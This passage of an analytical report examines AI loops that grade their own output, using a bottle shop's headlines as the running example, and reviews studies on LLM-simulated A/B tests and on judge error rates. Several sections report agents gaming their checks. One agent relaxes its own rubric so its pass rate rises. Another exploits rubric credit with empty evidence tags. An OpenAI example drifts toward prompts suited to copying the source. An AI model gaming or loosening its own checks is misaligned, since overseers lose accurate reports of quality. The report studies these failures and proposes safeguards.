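Calibration can't help a loop choose between two headlines with the same predicted rate and the same known features, because it gives them the same calibrated rate even if people would respond to them differently. Avoiding this problem requires what Persson and colleagues call surrogacy, meaning that once the prediction and the features are known, knowing which version people saw adds no information about how they responded. A second condition, comparability, requires the relationship between predictions and real clicks to stay the same in the new setting. A shop can check its old tests for violations of surrogacy, but either condition could fail for a new kind of headline, and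 the shop most wants forecasts for new headlines.

The study also estimates the average effect of questions, while the shop has to choose individual headlines. A model could get that average right and still misjudge many pairs.

### Confidently wrong about published experiments

The most favourable headline figure comes from economics. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could predict 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers on experiments in real settings, such as job training schemes. For each conclusion, the model read a description of the experiment and chose among the true finding, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

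Accuracy varied widely between conclusions, which the average doesn't show. Over 20 attempts per question, the model was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%. If its wrong answers were as consistent as its right ones, about one in five of its consistent answers was wrong, and asking again wouldn't reveal which ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that predictions fail more often on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is weak. For GPT-4o's best results, topic and sentiment together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to identify which predictions will be among the 18% that fail.

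The 78% doesn't carry over to advertising copy. Journals favour clear and interesting findings, so "no relationship" was presumably the right answer less often than it would be in a company's own tests. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and it did at least as well on papers from 2024. Chen and colleagues take this as reassurance that it wasn't remembering results. But economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before publication, so the model could have seen drafts of some of the 2024 papers.

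### Simulated customers

The best recent results come from asking a model to respond in the role of many different customers. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built 935 personas at Amazon from anonymised records of shopping behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took on each persona, looked at both versions of a design and rated each version from 1 to 10. The version with the higher average rating was the predicted winner. The benchmark had 20 tests that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions.

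| What the model knew about customers | Click tests predicted correctly | Subscription tests predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 65% |
| One typical shopper | 40% | 60% |
| Demographics of 935 personas | 65% | 30% |
| Full profiles of 935 personas | 75% | 80% |
| 1,000 personas from public purchase records | 70% | 90% |

The model got 31 of the 40 tests right when it had information about customers, far more than luck would normally produce, but was close to guessing without it. Benomar and colleagues report that SimAB, an earlier system with invented personas, agreed with 67% of 47 tests.

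Accuracy would probably be lower in use. The researchers started with more than 90 tests and dropped those without a clear result. That makes the scoring cleaner, but a shop can't know in advance which of its tests will have a clear result. They also compared four ways of asking the question on the same 40 tests and kept the best. The larger Claude Opus got 60% right with that format and 75% with another, so part of Sonnet's lead may come from choosing the format that suited it. With 20 tests per measure, each test changes the score by five percentage points, which may explain the odd 30% result from demographics alone.

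All three Claude models did better when they compared the versions side by side than when they rated each one separately. With separate ratings, Sonnet's accuracy was 40% on clicks and 45% on subscriptions. In any of the loops described so far, if the score is supposed to reflect likely clicks, the grader should probably compare the new headline with the current one instead of scoring it alone.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), also at Amazon, reached a more cautious conclusion. They simulated 67 marketing tests with an unnamed off-the-shelf model, using 1,000 agents per test, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part. The simulation predicted the direction of the result correctly 70% of the time.

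Hut and Masoero conclude that that figure isn't clear evidence of skill. The simulation tended to predict improvements, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, about nine fewer tests than the simulation got right. The real results were also so noisy that running the same experiment twice would give the same direction only 69% of the time, which left little room to do better.

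The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. Adjusting the simulation to customers' earlier behaviour reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the experiments. Since the real effects were tiny, predicting no effect every time might have been almost as accurate.

*SimGym* sends agents to browse online shops, with personas drawn from each shop's own traffic. In a first version with 20 shops (*SimGym*, 2026), the agents matched the direction of real customers' responses 69% of the time, compared with 52% when they had only a shopping intent. In a later version using Gemini 3 Flash on 50 shops (*SimGym*, 2026), they matched it 77% of the time, compared with 51% when they knew only which product to look for.

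In both this work and the persona study, accuracy fell to roughly chance on most measures when the model had no customer data. That fits Park and Choi's argument that the grader lacks information about its audience. It also makes the distinction between a grader inside the loop and evidence from outside less clear, because the data that helped the model was a record of what real people had done.

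Training a model on past campaigns would be another way to supply that record. Persson and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary usage data wouldn't be enough, because a model can learn what difference a change makes only if the data records which version each person received. Even then, they expect the model to work best for changes similar to those it was trained on. The Facebook system described earlier shows that past results can train a better writer, but forecasting how a single headline will perform is a different task.

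### Using a forecast to shorten the test

A forecast of uncertain quality can still save traffic if the shop combines it with real responses. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, by Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), builds on a method that has predictions for everyone and real responses from only some people:

```
estimate = average real response
           + w × (average prediction for people without a response
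                  − average prediction for people with one)
```

The weight w depends on how closely predictions have correlated with responses. If the predictions are useless, w is near zero and the estimate is nearly the same as the average real response. Good predictions correct for the possibility that the people who responded were unusually keen.

The researchers had three Mistral models predict individuals' ratings of films, jokes, books and music. The method reduced the number of real responses needed by up to 30%. If the bottle shop got the full 30% reduction, the 31,000 views per headline calculated earlier would fall to about 22,000. The researchers also tried a cruder method that uses only the predicted direction and makes the test more sensitive on that side. It greatly reduced the responses needed for films, but it could make the test less efficient for jokes, where the predictions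 were noisy. They have not tried either method on a live A/B test.

### Sealed predictions on unpublished experiments

The predictions about Amazon's tests, Upworthy's headlines and the agency's library were all made after the experiments had finished. The model may have remembered results, curators may have selected the successes, and researchers may have settled on whichever prompt happened to work. Hut and Masoero also point out that before a real experiment, nobody knows exactly which customers will see it.

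A company that runs many experiments could remove most of these doubts. Before each experiment starts, it would fix the model, the prompt, the personas and the rule for abstaining, and file the prediction with someone outside the team. Every experiment would count, including those that end without a clear winner. The prediction should give a probability for each outcome (better, worse or no detectable difference) so the scoring can penalise confident mistakes. Nobody who runs the experiment or decides when to stop it should see the prediction.

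The company would use the same experiments to score sealed predictions from its own experts and fixed rules such as always predicting that the variant wins or that nothing changes. It would also run the grader twice, once with only the text and once with customer data.

The number of experiments needed depends on how much better than guessing the grader is. If each version wins half of the clear results, a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to 57% accuracy, and distinguishing that from guessing would take about 400 clear results. If a third of experiments have no clear result, the company needs to run about 600 experiments. A grader that abstains half the time but reaches a kappa of 0.3 when it answers would need about 260. Few bottle shops could run that many experiments, but a large retailer or an advertising platform could.

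If the text-only grader clearly beat the fixed rules, Park and Choi would have to accept that reading the text can replace some of the waiting. If only the version with customer data beat them, a shop would need records of its own audience before it could rely much on predicted clicks.

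## What happens when the loop also rewrites its rubric and instructions

So far the rubric has stayed the same while the headlines changed. Many agents also run a slower loop between batches. After scoring 100 headlines, the agent looks for patterns in the failures and changes something before it writes the next 100. It may edit the writer's prompt, save a lesson such as "check the delivery terms before mentioning shipping", reword a criterion or move the pass threshold. The agent in *ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) even writes its own practice tasks, although it gets the answers by running code instead of asking a model.

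An agent can change the headlines it writes by revising its prompt or lessons, and change how it scores them by revising its criteria or thresholds. If it does both at once, it can no longer tell from the pass rate whether its headlines have improved.

### How a pass rate rises when the standard falls

Suppose 60 of the first 100 bottle headlines pass, and many of the others fail because the product page doesn't support a claim. The agent tells the writer to be more accurate. It also decides that the factual criterion is too strict, and changes "every claim appears on the product page" to "every claim is reasonable for an insulated bottle". In the next batch, 82 headlines pass. Here are invented results for both batches under both rubrics:

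| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 60 | 78 |
| Second batch | 63 | 82 |

The pass rate rose by 22 points from the first batch of headlines to the second, but regrading the first batch with the new rubric raises its pass rate by 18 points. Under either rubric, the second batch's pass rate is only three or four points higher than the first's. The shop can work this out only if it has kept the old headlines and the old rubric.

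A lenient grader also keeps harmful lessons in place. *The Blind Curator* (2026) describes how an agent stops deleting them when its grader reports failures as passes, because those failures no longer count as evidence against the lessons.

### Good reasons to change the criteria

The rubric should stay open to change, because people discover what they want by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), according to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026). An editor may approve a rubric, read 40 headlines that begin with "Stay Hydrated", and only then realise that the phrase sounds preachy. Adding a rule against it would improve the ads, even though it would lower the pass rate. The 2024 paper's tool, EvalGen, helps by proposing criteria based on the user's own analysis of outputs.

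A fixed test can also hold an agent back. University of Cambridge researchers argue in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that an agent can't improve beyond what its test measures, so they make the test harder as the agent improves. But a harder test isn't always a better one. Requiring every headline to rhyme, for example, would make a rubric harder to satisfy without necessarily improving the headlines.

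Standards can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It kept only pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1%, and within the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed about the same.

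An editor who passes fewer headlines in December than in January may therefore have become pickier. Asking which of two headlines is better should give more stable answers than asking whether one is good enough. The shop can also mix some January headlines into the December batch and see whether the editor's verdicts on them have changed. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

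### Building a grader from small fault detectors

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the grader change but tie it to a few trusted examples. Their grader consists of small detectors that each check for one kind of fault and return "fault", "clean" or no verdict. Some inspect the text, some run it as code, and some send a model one narrow question. In the bottle example, one detector might check for delivery claims that aren't on the product page.

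The system can fail an item if any detector finds a fault, if all of them do, or if a minimum number do. A pass means only that the grader found no known fault.

The system uses three sets of tasks. Ten reference tasks, five with good outputs and five with bad ones, have trusted answers. A model labels new outputs by comparing them with those answers. Another 59 to 73 tasks have no labels. A locked test set of 40 to 48 tasks is for measuring results, and neither the grader nor the agent learns from it.

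In each round, the system collects the bad reference outputs that the grader passed, along with unlabelled outputs on which the detectors disagreed or had no opinion. It groups these by type of fault and has a model write a detector for each recurring group. A new detector must catch at least half of its group and raise no alarm on outputs known to be good. The system then looks for the combination of detectors with the highest value of:

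```
(agreement with the reference labels)
  × (agreement with the detectors' majority verdict on unlabelled outputs)^w
  − λ × (size of the combination)
```

The constants w and λ set how much consensus and simplicity count. Consensus matters because a combination could fit ten items perfectly and behave erratically on everything else. But consensus can't show that the majority is right, so the system still needs the reference labels.

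Zhang and colleagues then used this grader to train an agent that wrote lessons for itself from its failed attempts. They compared its improvement with that of the same agent trained on correct verdicts or, for reports, on the best rubric available:

| Task | Share of the improvement retained |
|---|---|
| Python programs | 106% |
| Database queries | 110% |
| Analyst reports | 88% |

The two figures above 100% are within the noise. Each comparison uses three runs per method and takes the best score from each run, which probably overstates how well both methods perform.

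These figures are little help in judging the grader. On database queries, its verdicts were correct only 50% of the time, yet the agent improved as much as it did with correct verdicts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a failed attempt comes with a specific error message, which can teach the agent something even if the verdict is wrong. So a shop can't conclude from improving headlines that its grader is fit to approve them for release.

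The database task also shows where detectors stop working. At first, most queries failed to run, and the grader reached 85% agreement. After the researchers gave the agent better information about the database, the remaining errors were mostly queries that ran but returned wrong values, which simple detectors couldn't catch.

Two rules kept the grader from becoming meaningless. Each combination of detectors had to give a usable verdict on the reference items, and it could not pass, fail or abstain on everything. In all three runs without these rules, the grader for reports passed 94% to 100% of the agent's attempts. Removing the rules for admitting and deleting detectors did not have this effect.

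### When the agent exploited the rubric

In the reports task, the existing rubric gave credit for tags that link a figure to its evidence. The agent learned to write the tag in place of the figure, and about 30% of its tags had no number beside them. Its rubric score rose by 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1. But when a stronger model outside the loop compared the new reports with the originals, it rated the originals better in 88% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

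Zhang and colleagues added one detector for tags without numbers and ran the loop again. The share of empty tags fell to about 1%. But the outside judge still preferred the originals, mainly because it disliked the tags themselves, which the task required. The researchers rewrote its instructions to explain the format and had it judge the same pairs again. These are the shares of decided pairs that the new reports won:

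| | Original judge instructions | Instructions that explain the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new detector | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the new detector | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The judge's new instructions raised the final win rate by 64 points, even though the reports hadn't changed. The detector raised it by about 25 points under the new instructions and by almost nothing under the old ones. The correction seems justified, since a judge shouldn't penalise a required format. But the researchers made it after an unfavourable result, and they don't report asking people which reports they preferred. They did publish all four numbers, so readers can see how much the result depends on the judge's instructions.

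### Separate loops for the measurement and the agent

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, use an inner loop to correct the measurement and a separate outer loop to improve the agent. Models answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each piece of work, and fixed rules turn the answers into scores. Every rule has a version number. When a rule changes, the system recomputes the past results it affects, so that old and new work are scored on the same basis.

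Ren and Ahn tried this on SharpInsight, their team's business-analysis agent. An audit found that the graders received only about 6% of the text of a typical long report, because the system had shortened reports to save money. When the graders received 20 of these reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share without contradictions fell from about 90% to 5%. If the team had released a new agent at the same time and not recomputed the old scores, the team could easily have blamed the new agent for the drop.

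Corrections can also make an agent look better. When the team removed questions on which two Claude models often disagreed, the number of recorded conduct problems fell from 63 to 14, although the agent had not changed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models grading other models can become consistent while moving away from human judgement. Ren and Ahn plan to add human labels.

In the outer loop, a new version of the agent must not decline significantly on any component, such as failures, delays or breaches of its instructions. The system reports the components side by side instead of averaging them, for the same reason that a headline rubric shouldn't average its criteria.

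Before relying on this gate, Ren and Ahn split their users into two random halves 4,000 times and compared the halves. A simple test reported at least one difference in 98% of the splits, although no real difference existed, because a few heavy users can shift a rate. A test that accounted for this gave false alarms in 4.5% of the splits, but it had low sensitivity. The failure rate would have to almost double, from 3.6% to 6.8%, for the gate to catch the rise 80% of the time. The team has not yet used the gate for a real release.

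### How OpenAI's example chooses a new prompt

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a worked example written with the consulting firm Bain, keeps the graders fixed and changes only the agent's prompt. The agent summarises sections of a document about a drug. Four graders check whether the summary includes the chemical names, is about 100 words long, resembles the source and preserves the important facts. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or its average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, a model rewrites the prompt and the agent tries again, with up to three attempts per section.

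OpenAI says that the loop ends by choosing the prompt with the highest cumulative score. The printed log covers five sections, and these are the three prompts with the best averages:

| Prompt version | Summaries graded | Average score | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 1 | 0.805 | 3.218 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.800 | 6.396 |
| 5 (chosen) | 3 | 0.802 | 9.630 |

Version 5 has the highest total score because the loop used it most. Its average is slightly below that of the original two-sentence prompt, and the two were never used to summarise the same section, so we can't tell from the log which is better. Contrary to OpenAI's description, the code restores the latest prompt that produced a pass and uses the cumulative scores only for the printout, although both methods select version 5 here.

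The chosen prompt bans paraphrasing and omitting anything, which is odd for a summariser, but the graders may explain it. A word-for-word copy of a long section would get full marks for chemical names and similarity, and would probably satisfy the grader that checks for missing facts. It would fail only on length, and three passes out of four are enough. The last summary scored 3.000 out of 4, which is what three full marks and a zero would give, although the log doesn't include the separate scores.

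OpenAI also demonstrates a more elaborate optimiser, which it says trains on one dataset and validates on another, but in the code the validation sections are the first tenth of the training sections. OpenAI calls the whole example simplified, keeps old prompts so a developer can restore them, and recommends that, in real use, people approve new prompts. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* describes a similar cycle that compares each fix with the previous baseline and never lets the model that proposed a fix grade it.

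### Human approval and frozen items

The bottle shop could have an editor approve every change to the rubric. The editor would probably reject "every claim is reasonable", but other changes are harder to judge from their wording. "No claim may contradict the product page" sounds much like "every claim appears on the product page", but it would allow the claim "Dishwasher Safe" if the page doesn't mention dishwashers.

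There is little direct evidence that human approval helps. OpenAI recommends it, and Ren and Ahn leave changes to the agent's specification to people, but neither measured how many bad changes a reviewer catches. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which lessons written by models brought no improvement, while lessons curated by people added 16.2 points. In *Autorubric* (2026), feedback from a rubric helped a model improve an agent's vague instructions, raising the score from 0.58 to 0.74, but instructions curated by experts scored 0.78. Both results suggest that people know something useful about instructions, but they don't show that a person can spot a harmful edit by reading it.

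The other safeguard is to re-grade a frozen set of old items after every change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a version of this for detecting unannounced changes in a model grader. People label a fixed set of items once, and the current grader keeps re-scoring them. Since the items and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between scores and labels must come from the grader.

When Li replaced the grader with a different model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When he made the grader's prompt stricter, it correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's results are good evidence that frozen items reveal a change in the grader, although he didn't test rubrics that an agent had rewritten for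 itself.

Frozen items can't show whether the new standard is better, because some verdicts on old headlines should change if the editor bans "Stay Hydrated". The two safeguards therefore work best together. The shop re-grades the old headlines, and the editor reviews only the changed verdicts to decide whether each is right. The editor then updates the labels, and the shop keeps the old labels as an earlier version.

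A frozen set also misses faults it doesn't contain. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that a new rubric can leave benchmark results intact and still shift verdicts on other material. The shop should keep adding headlines from recent batches and hide the set from the agent so that the agent can't tailor its rules to those items.

### How many frozen items are enough

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues needed only ten reference items to build a useful grader for reports. They also repeated the selection with random subsets of four, six and eight items. Agreement on the test set averaged 87% to 88% with these subsets, compared with 85% with all ten items. But the subsets came from the same ten items, and a nearly optimal combination was available from the start, so a harder task could need many more.

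Detecting a harmful rule change is a different job, and simple arithmetic gives a rough minimum. Suppose a change makes the grader pass a share f of the bad headlines it used to reject, and the frozen set contains k such headlines:

```
chance that at least one verdict changes = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

If a change lets through 10% of bad headlines, the shop would miss the problem 59% of the time with only five bad headlines to test on, as in the ten-item set. Catching it 95% of the time takes 29 bad headlines. If the change lets through only 2%, the shop needs 149, which means reviewing about 750 headlines if one in five is bad. These figures assume a perfectly consistent grader. Real graders vary, so the shop should first re-grade the set several times under an unchanged rubric to see how many verdicts change by chance.

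A retailer with several thousand labelled headlines could find out by experiment how many a frozen set needs. It would collect rule changes that agents had proposed and have editors use most of the headlines to decide which changes were harmful. From the remaining headlines, it would draw many frozen sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300, then count how many harmful changes each size caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. The retailer should also test sequences of changes, because ten small relaxations can do as much damage as one large one. If some editors saw only the wording of each change and others also saw the headlines whose verdicts had changed, the same experiment would measure how much human approval adds.

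## What must be measured before a self-assigned grade can be trusted

A loop's pass rate depends on the quality of the items, on how often the grader is wrong and on how many chances each item gets. Suppose 70 of the bottle shop's 100 first drafts are good, and the grader passes 90% of good headlines and 30% of bad ones:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| Failed | 7 | 21 | 28 |

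The pass rate of 72% is close to the true rate of 70% only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the shop released the 72 headlines, one in eight of them would be bad.

The loop rewrites the other 28 instead. Headlines that fail are often the difficult ones, so suppose each new draft is good only 30% of the time, and the loop keeps rewriting until every headline passes:

```
a rewrite is good and passes   = 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
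a rewrite is bad and passes    = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

bad share of passing rewrites  = 0.21 / (0.27 + 0.21) = 44%

bad headlines released         = 9 + 28 × 0.4375 = about 21
```

All 100 of the shop's headlines now pass, though about 21 are bad. The loop raised the number of good headlines from 70 to 79, but the pass rate now overstates quality by 21 points, compared with 2 points after the first round. A headline that needed rewriting is 3.5 times as likely to be bad as one that passed the first time.

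A cap of three rewrites makes little difference. About 24 of the 28 would pass within the cap, and 10 or 11 of those would be bad. The loop would hold the other four for a person, and about 20% of the released headlines would still be bad.

### Grading the same headline again

A model asked to revise sometimes returns the same text, so a loop can also give a bad headline extra chances to pass without changing it. If the grader has a 30% chance of passing a bad headline and its errors are independent, an unchanged bad headline has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five gradings. If the grader makes the same mistake every time, the chance stays at 30%. Most graders probably fall somewhere between.

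Repeated grading is harmful only if the loop stops at the first passing grade. If the shop decides in advance to grade every headline five times and take the majority verdict, only 16% of bad headlines would get through, assuming the grading errors are independent. A loop should log every grading, including the failures, because someone who sees only the final verdict can't tell whether a headline passed its only grading or just one of five.

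### Recovering the true rate from the pass rate

If the shop knows how often its grader is wrong, it can work backwards from the pass rate of the first round:

```
pass rate   = 0.90 × share good + 0.30 × (1 − share good)

share good  = (pass rate − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)
            = (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60
            = 0.70
```

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and uses the same two error rates as an example. With those rates, the uncorrected pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of items are good and too low when more are.

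The correction doesn't work on the loop's final pass rate, because the loop retries until the grader passes the output. Putting a final pass rate of 100% into the formula gives an impossible good share of 117%. With these error rates, the pass rate on a large set of first gradings must fall between 30% and 90%. If a shop sees 97%, either the error rates are out of date or the figure includes retries. A shop that records each round separately can correct each round's pass rate. The first rewrites, for example, would pass 48% of the time, which correctly gives a good share of 30%.

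The shop has to estimate the error rates from headlines that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the answer. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 graded items and 200 labelled ones. The usual confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, while their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as it should. But when they estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots, the corrected intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

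### Combining a few human labels with many model grades

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to use the same data. Benomar and colleagues used it to reduce the number of real responses they needed. Here, human labels take the place of those responses, and model grades take the place of predictions. The method starts with the share of good headlines among the labelled ones, then adds w times the difference in pass rates (unlabelled minus labelled). In the basic version w is 1, and a refined version chooses w according to how well the grades track the labels.

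Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples even the basic version gives a more precise estimate than the error-rate correction. Their formulas show how large the difference would be for the bottle shop. Suppose editors label 200 headlines chosen at random, and the grader scores so many others that chance in their pass rate no longer matters:

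| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, w = 1 | ±5.5 |
| Prediction-powered, w = 0.625 (the best value here) | ±5.0 |

With this grader, the error-rate correction is worse than ignoring the model grades. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to being worth using. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The best prediction-powered estimate makes 200 labels as informative as 320, which is useful but not nearly enough to replace the editors.

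However, prediction-powered inference needs labelled headlines that resemble the rest. Suppose the editors deliberately collect 100 good and 100 bad headlines to learn the grader's error rates. The basic version of prediction-powered inference would then estimate that 62% of the shop's headlines are good, instead of 70%. The error-rate correction would still give 70%, because it uses the labels only to measure how often the grader is wrong about each kind. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason.

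Two other papers address which items people should label and which model grades to use. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies these methods to AI assumes that the choice of items to label doesn't depend on earlier results. A shop that sends its editors only the headlines that confused the grader breaks this assumption and needs a method that accounts for selective labeling. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a way to filter model grades. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots, so the researchers trained a second program to predict where the two would agree and used its predictions to choose which grades to keep.

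All these methods estimate how many headlines are good, but not which ones. The shop can use them to decide whether to trust its loop, but not whether to approve a particular headline, such as "Free Shipping on Every Bottle".

### Error rates that change with the writer

Reusing old error rates is tempting because labelling is expensive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when the writer changes. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, and used Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

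| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The wrong model scored higher on the raw grades, and correcting the grades with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. Only the prediction-powered estimate put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead.

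Fiedler recommends checking one figure before using any correction: the share of good items the grader passes minus the share of bad items it passes. The bottle shop's grader scores 0.60. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. The correction divides by this figure, so when the figure is low, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large mistake in the estimate.

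The figure can give a warning, but a reassuring value doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the figure showed no clear difference between them. The shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points.

A content team should therefore measure the grader's error rates again whenever it changes the writing model or its prompt. Even if neither changes, error rates measured on first drafts may not apply to headlines that the writer has revised in response to the grader's complaints. The essay and translation experiments give reason to expect the grader to score these revised headlines more generously.

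### What 89.57% agreement meant at Amazon

MarketingFM, the Amazon system discussed in earlier sections, was the subject of the largest published test of a model grader on advertising copy. Its grader, AutoEval-Main, combines the fixed rules and relevance scores described earlier with a score for generality, meaning that an ad isn't so specific that it excludes part of the audience. Liu and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 150,000 ad texts for 10,000 search terms.

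The reviewers accepted 97.21% of the ads, and the grader agreed with them 89.57% of the time. A program that accepted everything would therefore have agreed with the reviewers more often than the grader did. The published figures are enough to reconstruct all four outcomes, as shares of all ads:

| | Grader passed | Grader rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 88.31% | 8.90% | 97.21% |
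| Reviewers rejected | 1.53% | 1.26% | 2.79% |
| Total | 89.84% | 10.16% | 100% |

The grader passed 55% of the ads that reviewers judged bad. The 1.53% that Liu and colleagues call a false positive rate is the share of all ads that were bad but passed, and reviewers judged only 2.79% of all ads bad. The grader also rejected 9% of the good ads, and reviewers found about seven of every eight ads it rejected acceptable.

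The grader still reduced the share of bad ads, from 2.79% before grading to 1.70% among the ads it passed. Whether that improvement is worth replacing a tenth of the ads depends on how much damage a bad ad does and how much a replacement costs.

The 89.57% agreement also depends on a lenient threshold, since the grader passed any ad that scored at least 2 for relevance and 3 for generality. The writing stage required a 4 for relevance. With thresholds of 4 and 3, the grader passed only 35% of the bad ads but rejected 36% of the good ones, and agreement fell to 63.76%. If Amazon cares most about keeping bad ads away from customers, the stricter thresholds may be better despite the much lower agreement.

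The reviewers' own mistakes make all of these rates uncertain. On rechecking a sample, Liu and colleagues found that 3% of the acceptances were wrong, as well as the 29% of rejections mentioned earlier. They combine these into an error rate of 3.71% and regard it as confirmation that the labels are trustworthy. But the reviewers rejected only 2.79% of the ads, so an error rate of 3.71% is large by comparison:

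```
bad ads the reviewers accepted  = 0.03 × 97.21% = 2.9% of all ads
bad ads the reviewers rejected  = 0.71 × 2.79%  = 2.0% of all ads
```

If the recheck was right and the sample was typical, the reviewers missed about 60% of the bad ads. Some of the grader's apparent false rejections and false passes may therefore have been correct. The grader's actual false-pass rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 91%, depending on how its mistakes overlap with the reviewers'. Rechecking the ads on which the grader and the reviewers disagreed, and a sample of those on which they agreed, would narrow this range considerably.

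### Letting a model update the grader

AutoEval-Update is Amazon's method for updating the grader as standards change. Each day, the system would choose 1,000 search terms from about 20 million and send their ads to human reviewers. A stronger model compares the reviewers' verdicts with the grader's, diagnoses the disagreements, and proposes new criteria and thresholds. The process repeats until agreement is high enough or stops improving, and an expert reviews the final version before it is used.

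Liu and colleagues simulated this with their existing labels and tried three ways of choosing the ads for review. The last column here is what remains after subtracting both kinds of error from 100%:

| Ads chosen for review | Bad ads passed | Good ads rejected | Reported agreement | Agreement implied by the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 20.69% | 10.92% | 68.39% | 68.39% |
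| At random | 14.37% | 15.52% | 70.67% | 70.11% |
| Those the grader was unsure of | 17.82% | 10.34% | 72.69% | 71.84% |
| A varied selection | 13.22% | 22.41% | 66.89% | 64.37% |

The figures in three of the four rows don't add up, although the differences are mostly small. Liu and colleagues write that every strategy improved on the original prompt, but the varied selection lowered agreement on both measures. The error percentages all correspond to whole numbers of ads in a set of 174. If the test used that many ads, the best result came from six more correct verdicts, which could easily be luck.

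The original prompt's 68.39% agreement is hard to compare with 89.57% because the two tests contained very different mixes of ads. At least a fifth of the ads in the smaller test were bad, compared with 2.79% in the large one. With its error rates unchanged, AutoEval-Main would agree with reviewers only 68% of the time if half the ads were bad. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without the share of bad items in the test.

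The clearest result is that experts suggested better thresholds than the critic did. Agreement was 51.72% with the critic's thresholds and between 70% and 72% with the experts', based on the reported errors. This difference is too large to be due to chance, even with 174 ads. In one example, the critic would have failed any ad that scored 5 out of 5 for creativity. Liu and colleagues conclude that a critic can propose useful criteria, but that people should set the thresholds and test them on labelled ads not used to write the new prompt.

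### Whether the live test tested the grader

Amazon also ran two randomised tests with real shoppers. In the first, on 3,000 search terms, click-through rates rose by 1.21 percentage points on phones and 0.38 on desktops, but either increase could be due to chance. About 10% of the ads didn't match the products on the page they linked to. The team fixed this by giving the writer products from Amazon's search results, and the share of ads that reviewers rejected fell from 15% to the 2.79% reported above. Better information for the writer may have removed more bad ads than the grader did, although the two reviews covered different search terms.

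The second test, on 10,000 terms, produced the increase in clicks described earlier. Search engines showed the new ads 8% more often on phones and 12% more often on desktops, and each click on a phone cost 0.35% less.

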